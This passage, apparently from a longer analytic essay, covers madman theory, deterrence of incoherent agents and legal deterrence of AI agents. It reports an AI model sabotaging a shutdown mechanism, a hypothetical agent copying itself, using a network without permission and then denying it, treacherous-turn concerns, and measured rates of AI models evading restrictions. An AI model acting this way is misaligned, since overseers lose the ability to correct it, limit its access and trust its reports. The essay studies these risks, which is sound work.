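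McManus's example of confined madness is the 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia that Hitler demanded. On 3 September the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, lamented that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". After meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus concludes that British officials expected Hitler to take account of consequences but thought he had extreme preferences about uniting Germans. They gave way partly because they believed, or at least hoped, that his extremism stopped there. Six months later Germany occupied Prague, where few Germans lived. The British still feared Hitler but no longer thought concessions would satisfy him, and they soon promised to defend Poland.

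Her other three case studies are Nikita Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis, Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush, and Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan. She presents the cases as a test of whether the theory is plausible, since other factors, such as the opponents' determination, also affected the results.

### How a small doubt can cause a war

A reputation for madness also gives sane leaders a reason to imitate the mad. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, study this temptation with a game between two countries. Country A either keeps the peace or attacks. If it attacks, country B either surrenders or retaliates. If B retaliates, A either agrees to an armistice or escalates to total war. B's payoff from an armistice is w, which represents its relative strength and lies between 1 and 3. With w = 1.1, so that B is fairly weak, these payoffs fit their description:

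| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 3 | 3 |
| A attacks, B surrenders | 4 | 1 |
| A attacks, B retaliates, armistice | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| A attacks, B retaliates, total war | 1 | 0 |

If each country is certain that the other is rational, there is no war. If A attacked, B would retaliate, because it would expect A to stop at an armistice, which gives B a payoff of 1.1 instead of 1. A would end up with 2.9, less than it gets from peace, so it doesn't attack.

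Now suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that A is crazy, meaning that A always attacks and always escalates. After an attack, B has to judge the probability α that A is rational. Retaliating is worth 1.1α to B on average, because B gets 1.1 from a rational opponent and nothing from a crazy one. Surrendering is worth 1. B should therefore retaliate if α is above 1/1.1, or about 91%, and surrender if α is lower.

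In equilibrium, where neither country can gain by changing its behaviour alone, B and a rational A both choose partly at random. If B expected a rational A always to keep the peace, B would take any attack as proof that A was crazy and surrender, so a rational A would do better by attacking. If B expected a rational A always to attack, B would learn nothing from an attack. B would still be 99% sure that A was rational and would retaliate, so a rational A would do better by keeping the peace.

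If A is rational, it attacks just often enough to make B indifferent between retaliating and surrendering. That probability is (1 − p)/((w − 1)p), where p is the prior probability that A is rational. Here p is 0.99, so a rational A attacks 10.1% of the time. B retaliates with probability 1/w, or 90.9%. Attacking then gives A an average of 3 (0.909 × 2.9 + 0.091 × 4), the same as peace, so A has no reason to change its behaviour either.

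The chance of an attack is therefore 11%, made up of 1% from a crazy A and 10% (0.99 × 10.1%) from a rational A imitating one. B retaliates against 90.9% of attacks, so the probability of war is 10%. The simplified formula is (1 − p)/(w − 1), which gives 0.01/0.1, or exactly 10%. Acharya and Grillo put it at slightly over 10% because their printed formula adds the rational type's attack rate without first multiplying it by the 99% chance that A is rational. The difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point and does not affect their argument.

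A 1% doubt thus produces a 10% risk of war, and about 91% of the wars are between two rational countries. The multiplier, 1/(w − 1), shrinks as B gets stronger, so the risk would be 2% if w were 1.5 and 1% if w were 2. A stronger B gains more from retaliating, so a rational A can bluff less often.

A rational A gains nothing on average by bluffing. It still averages 3, as it would in a world without crazy leaders, while B's average falls from 3 to 2.78. A would gain if it could commit to bluffing slightly less often, because B would then surrender to every attack. But A would then be tempted to attack more often.

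In the same game, the risk of war rises as the prior chance that A is crazy approaches 9.1%, reaching 90% when that chance is 9%. Above 9.1%, B surrenders to every attack, so a rational A always attacks and no war occurs. A reputation for madness is therefore most likely to cause a war in this game when opponents almost believe it enough to give in. In Acharya and Grillo's full model, where either country may be crazy, feigning madness also brings no net gain when both countries are unlikely to be crazy, but it becomes profitable when one is likely enough to be. If the other country is also quite likely to be crazy, a rational leader may not feign madness.

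### What happened to leaders with mad reputations

If strong reputations for madness led opponents to surrender, leaders who had them should have done well. McManus tested this in *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021), the first statistical study of the theory to cover many cases. She used news reports to measure how mad other people thought each leader was. She examined how well leaders discouraged others from starting disputes at all (general deterrence) separately from how well they bargained once a crisis had begun.

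A reputation for madness made general deterrence more likely to fail. During a crisis, it sometimes hurt the leader too, though it could help under certain conditions. McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem, in which other states doubt that a leader they think is mad will leave them alone if they give in.

Her theory suggests that such a reputation is most likely to help when opponents have reason to think the instability concerns one issue or appears only under provocation, and when the concession does not make the leader stronger. McManus cites a model she developed with Andrew Kydd, in which a state that expects to lose little in a war may have more trouble getting its way peacefully, because its target fears that conceding anything will leave it weaker in the next conflict. On this view, seeming a little unbalanced would help a leader who demands an apology more than one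 who demands a strategic mountain pass.

This also explains why the data and the game of countries A and B lead to different conclusions. In the game, A has no further move after B surrenders, so the rules guarantee B's safety. Real governments have to deal with the same leader next year. If surrendering exposed B to another attack, it would be worth less than 1, and B would retaliate against opponents it now gives in to.

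The statistics don't establish causation. Leaders who pick fights attract both enemies and unflattering newspaper stories, so their aggression could explain part of the association even if nobody cared about their state of mind. Still, if a reputation for madness discouraged challenges, leaders who had one should have been better than other leaders at deterring disputes.

Studies of individual leaders also give the theory little support. McManus cites work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats. She contrasts this with some psychological research in which people who showed anger or emotional volatility won concessions in negotiations. But their opponents, unlike a threatened government, did not have to fear being bombed after they had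 agreed.

### Limited gains abroad, costs at home

The most favourable recent evidence for the theory comes from five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, by the political scientist Joshua Schwartz (2023). He found that being seen as mad gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, which is clearer support than most earlier work had found. But being seen as mad also does the leader significant harm at home, which may cancel the advantages. Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a description better than historical data can, because the researcher decides who reads which version. But people answering a survey do not risk their own country's destruction if they misjudge the leader.

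In *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* (Responsible Statecraft, spring 2025), Schwartz explained how losing public support at home weakens a leader abroad. Voters value competence, so they tend to disapprove of a leader who seems crazy. Foreign governments notice the disapproval and doubt that the leader can keep up a costly policy. This is partly why Nixon hid from the American public that he was trying to seem crazy.

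Schwartz uses President Trump's tariffs as a current example. In 2017 Trump reportedly told his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, to warn South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". Because the tariffs of 2025 threatened to hurt Americans as well as foreigners, a reputation for craziness might have made the threat more believable. The European Union, Vietnam and Israel did offer to lower trade barriers, and Britain made some limited concessions. But after voters and businesses became alarmed, Trump paused the tariffs for 90 days before he had struck any deals. He then temporarily cut the rate on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% without any specific concession in return. Schwartz argues that the retreat may have shown foreign leaders that Trump was less crazy than he wanted them to think.

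Six months later Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, were more sceptical. They attribute the concessions Trump did obtain mainly to America's economic strength. They think madman strategies repeatedly fail because leaders cannot persuade others that they are mad, cannot make clear what they want, or cannot reassure anyone who gives in.

Nixon's attempt in October 1969 failed because the Soviets did not understand it. He accepted some risk of nuclear war to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. He raised the alert level of some nuclear forces and, as Acharya and Grillo recount, sent 18 B-52 bombers loaded with nuclear weapons towards the Soviet Union. The Soviets eventually noticed the alert but could not tell what it meant, and some evidence suggests that they connected it with their border conflict with China.

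Canada, for example, lacked this reassurance in 2025. As Seitz and Talmadge describe, Trump justified measures against Canada by citing its defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade in turn, so Canadian officials struggled to know which concession would satisfy him. They also had reason to doubt that any would, because Canada had agreed to renegotiate its trade treaty during his first term and he had now reopened the new one.

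Seeming mad hurts a leader at home only if the public can punish the leader for it. A dictator who controls the press and the police may escape punishment. An AI system has no voters, but it may have operators who can shut it down, and they are likely to do so if they think it is unstable. As long as they can, a system that seems mad could lose its power before it can use its reputation.

### When the inconsistency is real

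All this evidence is about reputation, mostly for aggression. McManus studies what opponents believe about a leader, whether or not it is true. She notes that some leaders might be "irrationally peaceful", refusing to fight for emotional reasons, but that people would not usually call them madmen. The madman label therefore excludes leaders whose inconsistency makes them gentler, and it includes consistent leaders who are ruthless. Her statistics show how other states treated leaders with frightening reputations, but nobody has measured how coherent those leaders' choices were.

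Acharya and Grillo's model has the same limitation. Its crazy type always attacks and escalates when it can. By the definitions used here, that makes it coherent, because a ranking that always puts the most aggressive option first would fit everything it does. Acharya and Grillo say the crazy type doesn't have to be aggressive every time, as long as it chooses the aggressive option with sufficiently high probability.

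The introductory game gives a rough idea of what a more erratic type would change. Suppose the crazy A attacks only half the time and, after retaliation, escalates only half the time. B then has less to fear from retaliating, and an attack is weaker evidence of craziness, so a rational A must bluff less often to keep B in doubt. If the crazy type attacks with probability c and escalates with probability t, the risk of war becomes ct(1 − p)/(w − 1). With c and t both at one half, it falls from 10% to 2.5%. Imitating an erratic agent is less useful than imitating a relentless one, because opponents have less reason to surrender to an erratic agent.

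The comparison between p and r, the chances of attack after defiance and after compliance, still applies to inconsistent agents. It requires only that the opponent estimate these chances, whether or not the agent is pretending. An agent that has behaved erratically for years doesn't even have to persuade anyone that it is erratic, as a pretender does. But real inconsistency makes reassurance harder. A sane leader feigning madness can privately promise to stop and then do so, whereas an inconsistent agent may make the same promise sincerely and attack anyway.

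An inconsistent agent's leverage therefore depends on what triggers its violence. Run-to-run variance gives it no leverage if it is equally likely to attack whatever other people do. Context-dependence can give it a good deal if the trigger is defiance, because other people can then stay safe by complying. If the trigger is the wording of a message or the order of items on a list, they can't protect themselves unless they discover the trigger. Temporal inconsistency makes the promise of safety weaker over time, because a concession may secure peace this year from an agent whose later preferences will lead it to attack next year.

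Internal division can strengthen a threat but weaken the assurance that should go with it. Schelling thought that President Kennedy may have gained something from senators who were angry at his restraint over Cuba, because they showed the Soviets and Cubans that his patience had political limits. He also described proposals to give German troops direct control of nuclear weapons, on the grounds that Soviet leaders would expect Germans to be less reluctant than Americans to use them. In both cases the moderate partner can point to a more dangerous one. But if the dangerous partner can attack without permission, the moderate one cannot promise that compliance will bring safety.

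An inconsistent agent can cause a war by frightening others, even if it seeks no concessions. Suppose a state thinks that a neighbour has a 5% chance of attacking in any given year, whatever the state does, and that an attack would mean a loss of 100 units. Over ten years the chance of at least one attack is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the expected loss is about 40. If the state could disarm the neighbour now while losing only 30, it would have a reason to strike first. If the neighbour were coherent, had the same weapons and wanted only one province, the state might instead give up the province or deter an attack with a threat of its own.

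## Can an incoherent agent be deterred?

Deterrence by punishment tries to prevent an act by threatening to punish it. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (1983), describes it as convincing the other side that the expected punishment outweighs the expected value of the act. A neighbour that consistently wants one province can make that comparison. If the province is worth 30 to the neighbour, and it sees a 50% chance of a punishment that would do it 100 units of harm, the expected punishment is 50 and attacking isn't worthwhile. An inconsistent neighbour may attack even when it faces the same odds.

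### From a threat to a decision

A threat of punishment works only if the target notices it and believes the threatener will carry it out. The punishment must also fall on whoever decides whether to act, and they must consider it when deciding.

Threats can fail against consistent targets too. According to Jervis, Japan's leaders had no doubt in 1941 that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war followed by a settlement. When Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops to Cuba if fighters there raided American property, both Cuban factions thought American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans. It can be hard to tell why a threat failed. Knopf (2013), in *Rationality, Culture and Deterrence*, gives the example of the probable use of chemical weapons in Syria that year. Either no threat could have deterred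 the Assad government, or the United States had not made its threat credible.

Context-dependence can keep an agent from noticing a threat. If operators warn an AI agent that they will shut it down for disabling a safety system, the agent may have forgotten the warning by the time it matters, and a copy working from different instructions may never have received it. Incoherence interferes least with believing a threat, since an agent with unstable aims can still judge correctly that its enemy will carry the threat out. But one faction of a divided government may believe a threat while another dismisses it, so the threat's effect depends on who is in charge at the time.

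Internal division also makes it hard to aim the punishment. In the cabinet of three ministers, majorities prefer a strike to a blockade, a blockade to talks, and talks to a strike. Suppose a neighbour threatens to answer a strike by freezing the country's foreign bank deposits. The threat horrifies the finance minister, who already ranks a strike last, so no vote changes. If the cabinet votes first between a blockade and talks, and then between the winner and a strike, it will still strike.

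The neighbour would do better to threaten something the foreign minister cares about, such as the country's seat in an international organisation. The foreign minister ranks talks first, a strike second and a blockade third. If the threat moves the strike to last place, a blockade beats both other policies by two votes to one, whatever the order of voting. The threat would then prevent the strike and remove the cycle. Knopf recommends that planners study debates inside an opponent's government, which public arguments about deterrence tend to neglect. A single agent whose preferences form the same cycle presents a similar problem. A threat that makes it prefer talks to a strike is not enough if it can still move from talks to a blockade and then to a strike.

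Delayed punishment may fail to deter a temporally inconsistent agent, even one that planned to keep the peace. Suppose the agent that halves the weight of everything after today could attack tomorrow, gaining 6 at once and losing 10 to sanctions a day later. Today it values the attack at −2 (3 − 5), so it plans to keep the peace. Tomorrow it will count the gain in full but still halve the sanctions, so it will value the attack at +1 (6 − 5) and attack. Like a delayed payment to such an agent, a delayed punishment has to be twice as large as an immediate one to have the same effect, and trials and economic sanctions usually take months.

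### Strange rankings and missing ones

In *Israeli Security and Enemy Rationality*, Louis René Beres (2017), a scholar of international law, sorts Israel's possible enemies into three groups to explain which unreasonable enemies a threat can still deter. Rational enemies value their collective survival above everything else. Irrational enemies value something else more, such as a religious duty or the safety of the regime, but may still rank their preferences in a fixed and transitive order. Mad enemies have no such order.

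An enemy that is irrational in this sense can still be coherent, and threats against what it values can deter it. In a 2020 essay on American nuclear strategy, Beres suggests that such an enemy might care most about avoiding shame or apostasy. A leadership that would accept the ruin of its cities to escape humiliation may decide not to launch an attack that would humiliate it.

It can be hard to find out what an enemy values. Jervis observes that threatening to destroy Pol Pot's cities could not have coerced the Cambodian dictator. Around 1980, the American defence secretary Harold Brown wanted to threaten the Soviet leaders' instruments of power, including the army and the Communist Party. Jervis replied that if Soviet leaders believed their own claims of popular support, they might expect the party to recover after a war. To choose the right threat, a state needs to know what its enemy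 believes as well as how it ranks outcomes.

Beres thinks no ordinary threat can deter a mad enemy, because its preferences have no stable ranking that a threat could target. He recommends preparing to strike such an enemy first and to shoot down its missiles, though he considers such enemies improbable.

Having a ranking does not guarantee that a threat will work, either. In *Crazy States* (1971), the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror wrote about states that have extreme aims and may pursue them quite consistently. In *Strategic Rationality is Not Enough* (1991), Jablonsky, a US Army colonel, applies this idea to Nazi Germany and warns of leaders who choose effective means to goals that are beyond the pale of humanity or sanity. He quotes the philosopher Abraham Kaplan's example of a paranoid man who waits until dark before attacking his supposed persecutors. Kaplan said the man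 might be a master strategist but was no paragon of rationality. The man's strategy matters more for deterrence than his sanity, because light would put him off and a street lamp might therefore protect his victims.

An enemy with extreme aims may still be impossible to deter. If it values its goal at 1,000 and nobody can do it more than 500 worth of harm, it will consistently ignore every threat. Threats can also fail against an enemy with less extreme aims. Jablonsky recounts that President Sadat of Egypt was willing to risk military defeat in 1973 because a war could improve his political position even if he lost it. Israelis, most of whom thought nothing could substitute for victory, did not foresee that Egypt would start a war it could not win.

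The line between irrational and mad enemies is less sharp than Beres makes it. Beres writes that the actions of a mad leadership are "necessarily random and unpredictable", but lacking a consistent ranking does not make an agent unpredictable. The academic with three contracts lacks one and still chooses predictably between any two of them. Beres also lists inconsistent values, random influences and disagreement among leaders as forms of irrationality, which puts some agents without a stable ranking in the group that threats can deter. Incoherence comes in degrees, so it is more useful to ask how much a given amount of it weakens a threat than to ask whether an enemy is irrational or mad.

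### How noise weakens a threat

Economists and psychologists often describe imperfectly consistent choice with a formula in which better options are more likely but never certain. For an agent choosing between attack and peace,

chance of attack = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × net gain)).

The net gain is how much better attacking is than keeping the peace, after subtracting the expected punishment. The number k measures how closely the agent's choices follow that gain. At k = 0 the agent is equally likely to attack or keep the peace, and as k rises it chooses the better option more reliably.

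Suppose an attack is worth 3 to the agent. The table compares a steady agent (k = 2) with a noisy one (k = 0.1). The last column shows a context-dependent agent that behaves like the steady agent in 90% of settings and has a 50% chance of attacking in the rest.

| Expected punishment | Net gain | Steady agent attacks | Noisy agent attacks | Context-dependent agent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | 99.8% | 57% | 95% |
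| 5 | −2 | 1.8% | 45% | 6.6% |
| 9 | −6 | Under 0.001% | 35% | 5.0% |
| 43 | −40 | Practically never | 1.8% | 5.0% |

A punishment of 5 almost stops the steady agent from attacking, but the noisy agent still attacks 45% of the time. Raising the punishment to 9 only lowers that to 35%. The threatener would have to raise it to 43 to make the noisy agent attack as rarely as the steady one does at 5.

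A state that makes a successful threat loses little, because it rarely has to carry the threat out. Against the noisy agent, however, a state that threatens a punishment of 9 will have to inflict it in more than a third of confrontations. That may be acceptable for a trade sanction but not for a nuclear strike. Heavier threats are also harder to believe, because carrying them out would hurt the threatener more.

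No punishment can bring the context-dependent agent's attack rate below 5%, because it ignores consequences in a tenth of its settings and attacks in half of those. Its opponents would gain more by identifying those settings and keeping the agent out of them.

When nobody threatens it, the noisy agent is less dangerous than the steady one. It attacks 57% of the time, while the steady agent nearly always attacks because attacking is profitable. Noise therefore adds to the danger mainly where a threat would have deterred a steady agent.

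These percentages depend heavily on the number of options. With only two, an agent that ignores consequences attacks half the time. With 99 equally good peaceful options and one attack with a net gain of −2, the same rule would make the noisy agent attack about 0.8% of the time and the steady one about 0.02%. The noisy agent would still be about 40 times more likely to attack, but most of its random choices would be harmless. The model also assumes that the agent's ranking of the options stays the same and only its choices vary, so it describes run-to-run variance better than it describes cycles or changing goals.

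### How little rationality is enough?

In *Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1979), Jervis argued that deterrence requires much less than full rationality. A target does not have to calculate well if one option is plainly much worse than the other. It may even hold back because it has calculated badly. Throughout the 1930s, the British feared that Germany would destroy London from the air at the start of a war, which made them more reluctant to fight. Jervis recounts that they overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, and that Germany had neither the plans nor the aircraft for strategic bombing.

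The British error was consistent, however. A government that was terrified of bombing one day and dismissed it the next would have been much harder to deter. Jervis, in *Rational Deterrence* (1989), acknowledges that many findings do not fit the assumption of rationality and that behaviour is often inconsistent. His argument therefore shows that deterrence can survive mistakes, but it gives less reason to expect deterrence to work when an agent's aims change.

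Jervis's practical advice in *Deterrence and Perception* suits erratic opponents well. Leaders often try to apply just enough pressure to show that they are serious without making the other side desperate. Jervis thinks they overestimate their ability to do this, and advises them to allow a large margin for error. In laboratory tests, people who gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right answer were right only about 75% of the time. Leaders who feel sure they have judged an opponent correctly may be similarly overconfident.

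Adding pressure can backfire if it changes how the target sees its choices. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* (Berejikian 2002) bases deterrence on prospect theory, a model of choice under risk in which people tend to gamble more readily to avoid a loss than to win a gain. For example, someone who would take a sure $50 over a coin toss for $100 may still risk losing $100 on a coin toss to avoid a sure loss of $50. Knopf reports that researchers have recently warned against making an opponent feel that it is already losing. According to Jervis, Japan in 1941 and China in 1950 were in roughly that position because both thought that keeping the peace would badly erode what they already had.

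This form of context-dependence has a known trigger, so a threatener can plan for it, for instance by offering something in return to make backing down easier to accept. *Deterrence Theory Revisited* criticises deterrence theory for neglecting rewards of this kind.

Studies of crime provide some evidence on whether people who choose erratically can be deterred. In 2004, Bradley Wright, Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and Raymond Paternoster reported that the perceived risk of punishment made the most difference among those most prone to crime, including people with little self-control. Their data came from a study that had followed about a thousand people from birth in Dunedin, New Zealand. People with strong self-control seldom offended anyway, so the threat had little to prevent.

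The noisy-choice model produces the same pattern. Raising the punishment from 5 to 9 lowers the noisy agent's chance of attack by almost ten percentage points. It lowers the steady agent's by less than two, because the steady agent rarely attacks even when the punishment is 5. An erratic agent can respond more to extra punishment than a steady one and still be far more dangerous.

The timing and certainty of punishment seem to matter more than its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that a higher chance of arrest deters crime more effectively than a longer sentence. Courts in Hawaii tried jailing people on probation for a few days immediately after each violation. A trial published in 2009 found large falls in drug use and new arrests, but a later trial at four other American sites found no overall fall in arrests. Impulsive people can therefore be deterred,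 though quick and certain punishment does not reliably deter them.

The police can also count a partial effect as a success. A city that prevents a fifth of its burglaries has done well, and the noisy agent's fall from 45% to 35% is a reduction of about that size. The same reduction in the chance of a nuclear attack would do little to reassure a state.

### Taking options away

Punishment has no effect on an agent that ignores consequences completely, but limiting what it can do still changes its behavior. The economist Gary Becker made a similar point about markets in 1962. When the price of something rises, people buy less of it, and economists usually explain this by assuming that people weigh costs and benefits. Becker showed that people who choose at random will also buy less of it on average, because the price change alters which combinations of goods they can afford (Sundstrom 2014).

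Suppose a shopper has $100 to spend on loaves of bread and pieces of fruit, which cost $1 each, and chooses at random among all the ways of dividing the money. On average, the shopper buys 50 of each. If bread goes up to $2 a loaf, the average falls to 25 loaves, though the shopper has paid no attention to the price. The average falls partly because the shopper is now poorer. But even with another $50, enough to buy the old average basket, the shopper would buy only 37.5 loaves on average.

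The same logic favours deterrence by denial, which prevents an act by making it impossible or useless. Suppose an agent picks at random from ten courses of action, two of which are attacks. It attacks 20% of the time, whatever punishment anyone threatens. If an opponent makes one of the attacks impossible, the chance falls to one in nine, about 11%, and if the opponent makes both impossible, it falls to zero. Unlike a coherent agent, a random one does not look for another way to attack when one is blocked.

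Making an attack impossible works better against an incoherent enemy than making it useless. A good missile shield would discourage a coherent enemy from firing, because the missiles would achieve nothing. A random enemy would fire as often as before, so the shield would have to stop the missiles. This is why Beres recommends missile defence against mad enemies, and why the quality of the defence matters more against them.

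Becker's result offers limited reassurance because it is about averages. Peck (2006) shows that random shoppers' average purchases match those of a consumer with a consistent ranking, even though their individual choices can vary almost without limit. One shopper may always divide the money equally between bread and fruit, while another tosses a coin and spends it all on one or the other, yet their average purchases are the same. An agent's average response to restrictions may likewise look orderly while a few of its choices are extreme.

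The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not really done without rationality, because Becker still assumed that consumers take prices as given (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). Denial similarly assumes that someone else can limit the agent's options and that the agent cannot restore them. Unlike a shopper, who cannot spend money that isn't there, a powerful state can restore its options by building more missiles.

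Denial can also require force. A state that attacks a supposedly mad enemy to disarm it may start the war it feared, and may be wrong about the madness. In 2020 Beres judged that attacking North Korea or Iran first would probably do more harm than good. He saw neither country as apparently irrational or mad, and he preferred long-term deterrence.

### Which AI should the law punish?

Courts deter people and companies by threatening to take away money and freedom. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask how the law could do the same to AI agents. They accept that human owners should pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but argue that owners cannot foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes. They compare an AI agent to a supermarket employee who commits murder. The law may sometimes hold the employer liable, but it also needs to deter the employee,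 who can most easily prevent the crime.

Deterrence can work on an AI system that feels no fear. Agents already change their methods when a tool fails or an approach is too slow, and Arbel and colleagues expect competent ones to treat legal penalties as another obstacle to their goals. But the penalty has to fall on the agent whose goals caused the harm. They call the link between an AI's actions and a responsible human "thin" identity. "Thick" identity also requires dividing AI systems into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals.

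In one hypothetical case, a home assistant tries to improve a slow internet connection by making 17 copies of itself and consulting models from several other companies. The group ends up routing traffic through a defence contractor's network without permission. When federal agents investigate three months later, some of the models have long since shut down, and the others insist they stayed within their instructions. Nobody can tell which system made the decision, or whether anything that shared its goals still exists.

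The article uses identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the problem. Whenever either twin does something wrong, everyone blames Anna. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to tell the twins apart. But suppose both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to Betty's crimes, or give her own money to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter these twins, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. The law therefore can't decide whether to treat twins as one agent or two just by counting people, because the answer depends on how their goals fit together.

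Unstable goals would make deterrence even harder. If Betty wanted something different every morning, a court could not know which penalty would matter to her the next day, even if it always caught the right twin.

The twins' problem arises in practice with copies of an AI model, because shutting down one copy is a weak punishment if the others share its goals. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when they were told in their instructions that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. This is weak evidence, because changes in wording also affect models' choices for no apparent reason.

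Their remedy is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its actions would have legal effect only if they carried a secure digital certificate. The AI system that held the main key could give other systems limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public register would link each A-corp to its human owners.

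Arbel and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce coherent agents without anyone having to read an AI's goals. A system needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so a keyholder has reason to share control only with systems that share its goals. Suppose one copy of a model is trying to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another is trying to book one to Copenhagen. The copy with the key can let the other compare taxi fares to the airport but not buy tickets. A-corps whose keyholders share control carelessly will waste their assets and go bankrupt. The surviving A-corps should therefore behave as if they had consistent goals, and fines should deter them.

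The main objection is that a coherent AI system with property may be more dangerous than an incoherent one without it. It could obey the law for years while it accumulated resources, then turn on people once it was strong enough, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could watch and confiscate an A-corp's assets, that lawful profits would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend a system they benefit from. These replies are strongest while the courts and the other A-corps are more powerful than the rebel, and deals with misaligned AI systems have the same limitation.

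Bankruptcy is also a poor deterrent against very large harms. Suppose an A-corp owns $1 million and runs a 1% risk of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the A-corp can lose only its $1 million, so its expected loss is $10,000. Even a coherent A-corp would not spend more than $10,000 to remove the risk. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' losses to what they had invested, although courts could go further in some cases, such as fraud.

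Selection also removes badly run A-corps only after they have failed, which is too late if the failure is irreversible. Arbel and colleagues list catastrophic one-off harms among the objections to their plan but do not answer that objection. The best protection in their proposal may be its system of limited permissions. If banks and suppliers reject any transaction that exceeds an agent's authority, the agent cannot complete it through them, whether or not its goals are stable.

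## How can erratic choices cause a catastrophe without any aim to take over?

People usually correct an agent's mistakes after it makes them. If a controller cuts power to the wrong district, for example, the grid operator can restore it. This doesn't work when the choice is irreversible. An agent that makes an irreversible choice once, by chance, can do as much damage as one that planned it for years.

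### One bad morning

Suppose an agent looks after the only copy of an archive. Each morning it decides whether to keep the archive or delete it to free up storage, and on 999 mornings out of 1,000 it prefers to keep it. Once it deletes the archive, preferring to keep it on later mornings can't bring it back. If the agent were instead deciding whether to open the reading room, a lapse would keep readers out for only one day.

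The archive survives n independent mornings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for a clean test record. With a daily risk p of 0.1%, the danger builds up quickly:

| Mornings | Chance that the agent has deleted the archive |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The agent could destroy the archive without wanting it gone or wanting control over anybody, simply because it has the option every morning. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 mornings, its owners would have to reduce the daily chance to about one in 100,000.

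Improving the agent helps only if the improvement is fast. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 irreversible decisions a year, each with a 0.1% risk of disaster in the first year, and its developers halve the risk every year after that. The risks add up to 2 (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), so the chance of at least one disaster is about 86% (1 − e⁻²). Even if the developers cut the risk tenfold every year, the chance is 67%, nearly all of it from the first year.

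An agent that made the same choice every time would be safer in this example. Suppose it follows a fixed rule about the archive, and its owners think there is a 0.1% chance that the rule is to delete it. The risk on the first morning is then the same as with the erratic agent. But if the archive survives that morning, it will survive all the others, so the total risk stays at 0.1% instead of rising to 63%. The consistent agent adds a new risk only when it meets a new kind of situation.

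Other kinds of incoherence can lead to an irreversible choice without any randomness. The academic whose preferences among three contracts form a cycle would be stuck if she signed one that forbade her to resign, even though she would still prefer another. An agent whose preferences change over time needs to want the irreversible option only long enough to choose it.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives some figures for current systems. The model failed 0.8% of the time in one evaluation, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test of coding work, where testers supplied the beginning of the model's output, it still behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases. Anthropic's monitoring found that it got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. Most such actions are probably reversible,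 and tests like these often try to provoke bad behaviour. But a rate just under 0.01% could still mean almost 100 incidents in a million outputs, and if the rate falls thirtyfold while people use the model thirty times as much, the number of incidents stays the same.

### When any one of ten can act

Several agents who each decide once create the same problem as one agent who decides repeatedly. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) imagined a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects all the others. They showed that if each agent relies on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

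For example, suppose ten governments could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, but doing so would cause more harm than good. If each government independently has a 5% chance of misjudging this, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one sprays. With 50 governments, that chance rises to 92%. To get the risk for ten governments down to 5%, each government's chance of misjudging would have to be only about 0.5%.

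Stuart Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the government that sprays is likely to be the one that most overestimates the benefits.

These governments share an aim and differ only in their estimates, so each may be coherent. An incoherent agent can also go wrong by estimating the harm correctly but caring less about it that day. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* recommends group decisions, discussion before acting, or a norm of deferring to the rest of the group. A coherent altruist who understands the problem has a reason to follow this advice, and can ask why the nine others are holding back. An erratic agent may accept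 the same norm and then ignore it when it matters, so other people have to be able to enforce it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a general rule of conformity, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. The objection is a good one for reversible acts, because if ten inventors each try something the others think foolish, the useful inventions spread and people drop the rest. The objection is much weaker for irreversible acts. History is also a biased guide to the worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to record an experiment that killed everyone.

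### When copies err together

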